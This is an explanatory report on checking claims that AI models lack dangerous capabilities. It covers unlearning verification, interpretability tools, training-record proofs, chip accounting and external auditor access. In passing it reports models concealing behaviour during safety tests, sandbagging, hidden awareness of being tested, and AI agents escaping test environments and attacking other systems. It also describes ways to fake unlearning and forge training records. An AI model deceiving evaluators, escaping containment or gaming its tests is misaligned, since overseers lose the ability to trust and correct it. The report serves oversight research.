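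The filtered model also recovered part of its ability without training on any viral proteins. Training it on laboratory measurements of mutations in *non-viral* proteins closed 63% of the gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The unfiltered model improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead. A developer could therefore prove that a model was trained on no viral data and still be wrong to conclude that it can't do useful work on viruses. Maiwald and colleagues caution that their tests measure skill with viral proteins, and that nobody has established how such scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

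### Comparing a model before and after

Retraining takes time and requires control over the weights, so some researchers have looked for signs of unlearning inside the model. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, November 2026) first showed how easily a developer could fake unlearning. One fake altered only the final step that turns a model's internal activations into an answer. The other left the model unchanged and intercepted questions about the data it was supposed to forget. Verifiers who looked only at outputs accepted these fakes about 97% of the time.

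Their alternative, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), runs the same inputs through the original model and the supposedly unlearned one, and compares the activations in four ways:

- which parts of the network respond most strongly
- how far the whole pattern of activations has moved
- whether the input still has the same nearest neighbours among other examples
- how well it still fits in with examples of its own kind

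RUV then makes the same comparison for data that the model was supposed to keep, to rule out changes that affected the whole model. It accepts the claim if at least two of the four measures show an unusually large change for the forgotten data. In the experiments, RUV accepted 98.9% of genuine removals of a whole category and 94.9% of genuine removals of individual examples. It rejected more than 99% of the fakes.

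The verifier needs to run the original model and the one changed to forget the data in a system that exposes their activations and that the developer hasn't tampered with, but doesn't need to see the weights. The verifier also needs the forgotten data, a sample of the retained data and some reference examples. These requirements would be hard to meet for dangerous knowledge, because the original model has the dangerous ability and the forgotten data taught it. If the developer filtered the data from the start, there is no original model to compare.

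Zhou and colleagues tested RUV only on models that classify images, and leave generative models to future work. When a model had forgotten only three-quarters of the data it was supposed to forget, RUV still accepted the claim of removal 84% of the time if the data were whole categories and 65% of the time if they were individual examples. If the data were the literature on a pathogen, the remaining quarter might be all that an attacker needs.

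The larger problem is that RUV checks whether a model now processes certain data differently. This is evidence about the data's influence on the model, but the model may still have the ability. RMU pushes activations on the forbidden subject towards noise and keeps other activations unchanged, which closely matches the pattern RUV tests for. RUV could therefore accept a model that recovers its knowledge after being retrained on ten unrelated examples, and somebody would still have to retrain the model to find out.

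Alkhatib and colleagues would rather judge unlearning by what a model produces, partly because a developer can forge training records. They want developers to give a statistical guarantee, such as a limit on how often the model emits harmful content. This makes sense for a closed model whose users can't alter it. But like other limits based on tests of behaviour, these guarantees cover only inputs like the ones tested, and they would no longer hold if somebody retrained the weights.

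### What a checkable claim would state

The claim "We removed the dangerous knowledge" is too vague to test. A testable version would specify the attacker's budget, data and tools, and the level of ability that must not return. For example, a developer might claim that its filtered model will correctly answer no more than, say, 35% of a fixed set of questions without a search tool, even after up to 10,000 steps of training on up to 305 million tokens of published papers. An outsider with the model's weights could try to disprove this.

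The budget should include an amount of training as well as a sum of money, since computing gets cheaper, and it should include the attacker's assumed level of skill. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* observes that filtering slows attackers but doesn't block them, and that retraining a biological model has historically taken time and skill. If AI agents can do that work, a claim that relies on attackers being unable to retrain the model will no longer hold.

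Data needs its own entry because it can matter more than computing power. A claim may hold against someone with ten unrelated examples but fail against someone with the right hundred papers. Tools matter too because, given the result with the abstracts, the same filtered model could pass without a search tool and fail with one.

The level of ability should be fixed, based on what an attacker could do with it. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model matched its unfiltered counterpart, which is a sensible way to compare defences but doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. A very capable model might be dangerous after recovering half of what it had lost, and a small model can match its counterpart and still be harmless.

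Testers would also need a comparison model to show that their retraining works. *Deep Ignorance* used models with circuit breaking for this comparison, and the training that failed on the filtered models succeeded on them. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack might recover more than theirs did. Outsiders should therefore try several kinds of retraining and report the most successful, because an attacker needs only one that works.

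The result of a retraining test would matter for a closed model mainly if someone stole the weights, since ordinary users can't retrain them. A realistic test of an open-weight model needs the material that the developer thought too dangerous to include. O'Brien and colleagues used a harmless substitute and chose not to release the documents they had filtered out. Most outsiders will also have to use substitutes, which can show how durable the method is but not how quickly the model would learn the dangerous material. A government laboratory could hold that material and run the test itself, but everyone else would have to trust its report.

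## Do a model's internals or training records give stronger evidence?

A model's internals and training records give stronger evidence than test scores for some narrow claims, but not yet for the claim that a frontier model lacks a dangerous capability. Researchers can read some of what happens inside a model, but their tools are better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. Training records can show which data produced a model's weights, so they can be good evidence that the model never read certain material, but they are much weaker evidence about what it can do.

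If auditors search a model's activations for knowledge of a pathogen and find nothing, the result means little unless the search would have found such knowledge. They can test the search by planting knowledge in copies of a similar model and looking for it. Suppose the search finds all of 20 planted items. By the arithmetic that applies to a run of failed attempts, it could still miss about 14% of such items:

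$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

Knowledge that researchers planted last week may also be easier to find than knowledge the model absorbed over months of training.

Mahran gives a stricter condition. Let $\phi(s)$ be the model's internal representation of an input $s$, and $p$ the tool that reads it. If two inputs give different readings, the model must represent them differently:

$$p(\phi(s_1)) \neq p(\phi(s_2)) \;\Rightarrow\; \phi(s_1) \neq \phi(s_2)$$

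If a tool gives identical readings for two inputs, the model may be unable to tell them apart, or the tool may have discarded the difference. Identical readings can prove that a distinction is absent only if the tool preserves all the information it reads. Practical tools discard much of it because people can't make sense of thousands of raw numbers.

### Probes, autoencoders and patching

A linear probe is the simplest tool. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit a weighted sum that comes out high for one group and low for the other:

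$$\text{score} = w \cdot a + b$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, and the fitting chooses $w$ and $b$. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which linear probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. They also describe a probe that tracked a reasoning model's inclination to refuse a request. The inclination dropped sharply partway through the reasoning, before the model began its answer, a drop that nobody could have seen from the output.

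A probe needs examples of what it is meant to detect. Researchers can get a model to lie on purpose and record its activations. To build a probe for the capability in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, they would need activations from a model doing world-class work on novel weapons. A low score can also mean that the model stores the information in a form that no weighted sum of its activations can detect. A high score shows that the information is present, but the model may still be unable to use it.

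Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without labelled examples. An SAE is a separate network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of "features", and to rebuild the activations from those entries. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept, so an auditor could search the dictionary for features related to, say, making toxins.

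If there is no such feature, either the model lacks the concept or the dictionary is missing it. Dictionaries have left out a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually left the model predicting text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is for the SAEs of 2024, but Seth and Sankarapu also cite later studies in which SAEs did worse than linear probes, or even random baselines, on practical tasks.

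Activation patching tests whether the model uses a piece of information. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy the activations of one component from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the component carries something that affects the answer. But patching needs a behaviour to trace, so it reveals little about a model that has never shown the ability. And if the answer doesn't change, the information may have reached it by another route. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

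### Checking whether the model tried

These tools may be more useful to auditors for checking that a model cooperated with a behavioural test, because the test supports a claim of absence only if it did. Mahran shows that a model that controls one source of evidence, such as its written reasoning, can hide only what all the other sources miss, as long as the evaluator checks the sources against one another. Activations can be one of those other sources if the model can't shape them to fool the probe.

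Anthropic has tried something similar with natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a model turns activations into a written description, and another turns the description back into activations. Training rewards the pair for closely reconstructing the original activations. It doesn't directly reward true descriptions, although they became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

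According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the method detected this belief more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of them, the model never expressed the belief in words. But the method had a noise floor of 4% on the ordinary conversations the researchers used as controls, so a reading of 3% on a weapons test would not show that the model took the test for real use.

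### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers built SAEs because individual neurons, the small units inside a network, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Several studies in 2026 challenged that view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence that neurons mix concepts.

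Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in an open-weight Llama model fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". The connection is hard to see from what makes the neuron fire alone. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons were generally related to the fact.

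In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a neuron's behavior a written description can capture. Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced them with simulations based on the descriptions. The simulations repaired 73% of the repairable damage, and only for the neurons' strong activations.

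These results are impressive for understanding what a model usually does, but showing that it lacks an ability is harder because the missing 27% could matter. Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. However, that figure is an average over text, and a rare ability could depend on weak activations without affecting the average much.

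The job may also get bigger as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, although these were a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Ideally, auditors could show that a capability is absent by reading the weights directly, without running the model, because the result would not depend on which prompts the testers thought of. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains one obstacle. Concepts share limited space inside a network, so two that never occur together can still have a strong connection between them. The connection looks as if it has a function, but it may be useless or even slightly harmful to the model.

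Anthropic's researchers saw many such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku go unused over millions of tokens. Researchers explaining ordinary behaviour can reasonably ignore them, but an auditor looking for a dangerous capability can't dismiss a connection just because ordinary text never uses it, since the connections behind a capability that nobody has triggered would also go unused. Turner and colleagues studied this problem in a single-layer model, which is much simpler than a frontier system.

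Internal evidence has been more useful for refuting claims that a capability is absent than for confirming them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

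A complete explanation of a model could in principle show that a capability is absent, because no unexplained part of the model would remain that could contain it. Anthropic's interpretability team used to have such an explanation as its main long-term aim. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" by Google DeepMind's team.

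Anthropic shifted partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Evaluators therefore have less evidence when they read a model's reasoning to judge whether it made a real effort.

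The team is working on tools that translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. Lindsey thinks these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They would need to be even more reliable to show that a capability is absent. A monitor is useful if it catches some misbehaviour that other methods miss, but an auditor who treats a lack of alerts as evidence of absence needs to know how much the monitor fails to catch.

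Anthropic has full access to its own models and still can't explain them completely, so an outsider with less access can't reasonably claim to have searched one completely. This doesn't mean interpretability has failed, since the neuron results are recent and better tools may follow quickly.

### How an outsider could check where a model came from

Training records avoid the problem of interpreting activations. A developer claims that a particular set of data produced a particular set of weights, and a verifier checks whether it did. Published proposals differ in detail, but a check could go like this:

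1. *Commit to the data.* Before training, the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the training data, the code and the random seed that determines the order of the data. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the data, but any later change to the data would produce a different one.
2. *Commit to checkpoints.* During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals and publishes a fingerprint of each.
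3. *Re-run samples.* Afterwards, the verifier chooses some intervals at random. The developer hands over the checkpoint and data for the start of each, and the verifier repeats the training to see whether it leads to the next checkpoint.
4. *Screen the data.* The verifier searches the committed data for forbidden material.
5. *Match the model.* The verifier checks that the final fingerprint belongs to the model that users actually get.
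6. *Account for the chips.* The verifier compares the computing the developer declared with what its chips could have done.

Step 3 is hard because the same training on different hardware gives slightly different numbers. The verifier therefore has to tolerate small discrepancies, which a cheat can exploit. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind, called *Proof-of-Learning*. Rui Zhang and colleagues soon showed how to forge its records with less computation than honest training requires, by inventing data that made false checkpoints seem to follow from one another.

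Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud designed stronger checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). One uses the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just been trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data the developer says it used last, the record is probably false. This check takes little compute, since the verifier only has to run the model, and their methods caught every attack then known against *Proof-of-Learning*. But the test is much better at showing that the model was trained on the declared data than at showing that it was trained on nothing else.

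### What sampling costs, and what it misses

Suppose a developer saves 1,000 checkpoints while training a model. A verifier who re-runs 30 randomly chosen intervals between checkpoints would spend about 3% of the original training cost, or $15 million for a $500 million run. The verifier would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one falsified interval if the developer falsified 100 of them, but only a 3% chance if the developer falsified one.

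This is a serious weakness when the amount of secret material is small. Each interval covers 10 billion tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used only 305 million tokens of scientific text in their longest attempt to undo a filter, about 3% of one interval. Re-running samples is therefore likely to catch a developer that lied about most of its training, but it could easily miss one that secretly added a small set of texts on pathogens.

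Saving the checkpoints also takes a lot of storage. If each parameter takes 12 bytes, including the extra numbers needed to resume training, 1,000 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model take up 12 petabytes. The verifier also has to hold the developer's weights and data while re-running the training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, but they call that "a tall order" between rival states.

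A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without handing over the inputs. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a proof for training in 2024. For an image model with 10 million parameters, the verifier could check the proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each step of training on 16 images. Frontier models are thousands of times larger and need many steps.

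### Counting chip-hours

Computing records cover activity that the training log leaves out. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry of everything a data centre's chips have done, parts of which a verifier could confirm by re-running the work. If $H$ is the total number of chip-hours available and $V$ the number the verifier has confirmed, the developer could not have carried out a secret project needing $C$ chip-hours as long as

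$$H - V < C$$

UNSCOM did the same kind of calculation with Iraq's growth medium. This method works best when outsiders hold some of the records, as Iraq's suppliers did. Chipmakers and cloud companies could provide such records for AI. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips through their narrow supply chain is more reliable than looking for secret data centres.

The sum can rule out a large secret training run because $C$ is enormous, but it can't realistically rule out a little further training. A data centre with 10,000 chips supplies 240,000 chip-hours a day. Maiwald and colleagues estimated $50 of retraining for the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which would take 25 chip-hours at $2 per chip-hour. Retraining a model a hundred times larger might take 2,500 chip-hours, or about 1% of one day's total. To rule that out, the verifier would have to account for more than 99% of the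 chips' time every day.

Limits on how chips communicate have the same gap. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. The chips could then be used to answer users' requests but could not efficiently join a large training run. A group of 128 chips still supplies about 3,000 chip-hours a day, which is enough for the retraining in this example.

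A perfect record of one training run also would not reveal an undeclared copy of the model that somebody altered afterwards. Secure areas on a chip, called trusted execution environments, could show that the weights under evaluation are the same as those a company deploys. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a well-resourced state. They proposed equipping AI chips with a tamper-proof processor that could save snapshots of the chips' memory, and thought one version might take less than two years to design and test. Most of the other methods they surveyed needed years of research. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new hardware and could reveal an unlogged copy that an employee knows about.

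If the weights are open, no record kept by the developer can cover what users do with their copies.

### From clean data to missing ability

Even if a verifier could confirm the whole record, it would still have to establish that the data was clean. If a collection contained a million relevant documents, a filter that caught 99% of them would leave 10,000. Checking the result with the same filter would miss those 10,000 again, so the verifier needs a different search method. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026) also showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

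Even if a model's training data contains no dangerous material, that does not prove the model lacks a dangerous capability. It may be able to look up the missing information or work it out, as Maiwald and colleagues' protein model partly did with viral mutations.

Clean data is better evidence when the dangerous step depends on an arbitrary detail that nobody could derive, such as an unpublished laboratory result. A model that never saw the detail and can't look it up can only guess. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is at the other extreme because it concerns novel weapons, and even unfiltered data would contain no designs for them. A verifier could prove that the training data contained no such design, but that wouldn't show whether the model could invent one.

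## What can outside auditors of AI companies see and report today?

Outside auditors can see much more inside Anthropic and OpenAI than they could a year ago, including unreleased models and internal data. But most of the new access is for studying how models behave and how fast research is moving, with little for checking that a model couldn't help someone make a weapon. The companies can also keep much of the evidence out of what auditors publish.

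In September 2026 both companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI made this promise after its autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two companies have since set up different arrangements.

### Anthropic's resident evaluators

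Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators got company equipment and workspace. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive information.

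Basing an examiner inside the company partly solves the problem of advance notice. In 1991, the Soviet hosts used the negotiations before each visit to clean up their laboratories. An examiner who already has a desk and a login doesn't have to announce every question beforehand.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations. Accenture, which Anthropic has also engaged, less clearly meets this standard. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, which gives it commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should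 report, and no settled way to fund them.

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit whose expertise is much closer to the CB-2 claim than METR's. METR's published work at Anthropic has mostly been about automated research and the risk of models acting against the company. So METR has the best access but isn't the evaluator best placed to judge whether a model could help design a novel weapon.

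### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Models and records | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Two public reports |
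| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Public, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of rewards | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model | One public report, on released models only |

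Within the selected training run, METR can set its own priorities and run its own elicitation experiments. Transluce will mostly review OpenAI's tests, although it can use some of its own. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also has to approve the staff. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and warns that its staff will not have "employee-level" access.

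Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to people it hasn't pre-approved, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Goodfire's independence is less clear than the others'. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks the new arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That may be a good way to improve OpenAI's models, but outsiders shouldn't rely on it as they would on an audit.

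The rules on publication have improved since June. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before METR could publish it. In the new pilots, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI says the four assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". None of them covers whether a model has a dangerous capability in biology or chemistry. They could still make behavioural tests more trustworthy if they show that OpenAI's models don't deceive evaluators, or that OpenAI would notice if the models did.

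To check directly that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the assessors would also need permission to fine-tune it on dangerous tasks. Transluce's terms cover models, transcripts and documents but don't mention fine-tuning. In the contest run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, fine-tuning exposed the underperforming model that the auditors had missed.

### Government institutes

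The British institute has tested dangerous capabilities more broadly. Seth and Sankarapu count over 30 frontier models that it tested in 2024 and 2025 for capability, work as agents, and resistance to misuse. A government laboratory can also hold weapons-related test material that a nonprofit might not want on its computers. The institute mostly tested outputs, with access to some internals for a subset of the models. Developers gave this access voluntarily, and the institute's published reports describe what models did under test conditions.

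The United States replaced its AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. US government researchers tested the safeguards on Anthropic's models in June 2026, before the government lifted its export-control directive. *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the British AI institute, METR and Apollo all found evidence that GPT-5.6 reasoned about safety tests and concealed its behaviour during them. A government that clears a model based on such tests needs a separate reason to think the model did not conceal its behaviour.

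### METR's review of "not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best published example of outsiders checking a claimed limit. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This claim was about AI research rather than weapons, but it has the same form as a claim that an AI system lacks a capability, since both are claims that something is still below a stated level.

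METR also read the private version of that report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally consistent with 1.97, but readers would reasonably have taken it to mean a number further below 2.

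METR then made its own estimate, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

On an index of benchmark results, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

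Some of that acceleration has causes other than AI. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. A rough calculation applies that share to the increase over the old rate, so that AI alone would account for a factor of

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

If progress had tripled, the same calculation would give 2.6. Anthropic's factor and METR's may not measure exactly the same thing, but the evidence appears to allow estimates both above and below two. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

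Even with this access, METR couldn't settle the matter. Its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models in the index. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Much of the private evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

Readers can check far less than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

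In an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found basic mistakes. Anthropic relied on a small staff survey about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, and counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR thought it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field. The lack of such reports is some evidence, since many people were using Opus 4.6 and had good reason to announce such a result.

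### Who can demand access?

Anthropic and OpenAI set up these arrangements voluntarily. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge lets each company choose the auditor and the terms.

The European Commission can evaluate AI models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that EU law's research exemption covers such testing. If so, the Commission might be able to examine the model on sale but not the unreleased version that did the hacking.

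The Commission may also need help to use its powers. METR already gives technical assistance to the European AI Office while evaluating the companies the office regulates. This isn't improper, and it helps the regulator learn what to ask for. But it means that a second opinion from the Commission may come partly from the same small group of experts as the first.

California's SB 53 gives outsiders documents to read but no right to test a model. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, is even weaker. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", and it sets no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, China and the United States did not.

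### Do the rules presume access that auditors lack?

In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu rated 21 laws, codes and policies. For each one, they judged how much access the evidence it accepts assumes, and compared that with the access outside evaluators routinely had. Green means evaluators had enough access, amber means special arrangements could close the gap, and red means nobody yet uses the necessary access at scale.

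The ratings don't follow consistently from this method. Seth and Sankarapu coded SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models, as assuming the same evaluators and the same access, behavioural tests plus documents. Yet they rated Article 55 amber and SB 53 red. Their reason was that behaviour and documents can't verify SB 53's claims about catastrophic risk. That may be true, but it would then apply to Article 55 too, and it concerns what the evidence can prove rather than how much access auditors have.

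Seth and Sankarapu also write, incorrectly, that SB 53 has no civil penalties. Stelling and colleagues cite the section that allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four rows against the primary legal text, including the one for SB 53, so the other seventeen may well contain more mistakes. They did test what happens if the five most doubtful amber ratings change, and still found no instrument that outsiders could fully verify. But this test provides limited reassurance because they assume that auditors can't verify the absence of hidden objectives, so any instrument they read as requiring that finding will fail however they code the rest of it.

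Seth and Sankarapu's main argument doesn't depend on the ratings. Like Mahran, they point out that a model hiding a property produces the same test results as a model without it. This argument is convincing for hidden objectives, but they are less clear about capabilities. They list "bounded catastrophic capability" among the claims that behavioural tests can't support, and "narrow capability bounds" among those for which such tests are often adequate. Their table of claim types has a row for the presence of a capability but none for its absence.

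For capabilities, the argument is about right if the auditor can only send prompts, but it is too pessimistic if the auditor can fine-tune the model, at least when there are correct demonstrations to train on.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which auditors would add internal evidence from probes, activation patching, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Auditors would work in a secure computing environment, with pass marks set independently of the developer, and would publish the result even if unfavourable. The publication rule would be a clear improvement on current practice. But the claim they use as an example is that a model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons. Strong evidence of refusal would show that the safeguard works, but not whether the model could help if the safeguard were removed.

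### Redactions, model versions and insiders

Redaction resembles managed access, which limits what inspectors see, but it applies at a later stage. At Anthropic, METR saw the evidence, and the redactions limited what everyone else could see. METR can therefore reach a better conclusion than an inspector who has to judge a room from the doorway, but the public has to take more of that conclusion on trust.

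Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country under inspection that withholds something must try to show by other means that it is irrelevant. AI companies have accepted a weaker version of this rule. METR may reveal that a finding depends on redacted evidence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the evaluation's conditions and limitations as essential to the agreement. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside the audit team can compare them with the redacted version. The committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so it can only partly substitute for an outside reader.

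Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. The autumn assessment covered training and the speed of research, which competitors would like to know about. In a review of a weapons-related claim, the most informative evidence might be dangerous to publish even if it contained no commercial secrets.

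Auditors who receive only the finished model can miss an earlier version with different abilities or weaker safeguards. The dispute over what counted as a site in Russia was similar, since visitors could see one institute but not the premises next door. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Several of the new arrangements improve on this by covering unreleased versions. But OpenAI selects the models, and Transluce can't publish anything about those that OpenAI uses only internally.

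Inspectors in the Soviet Union did well largely because a defector had told them where to look. An employee of an AI company could do the same for an auditor by mentioning something such as an unreported test or an undeclared copy of a model. Apollo's terms with OpenAI make this difficult. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

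Confirmation protects readers from gossip and honest mistakes. But it would have been of little use with the Soviet defector Vladimir Pasechnik, whose information was valuable because the Soviet government denied it.

The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications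 about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

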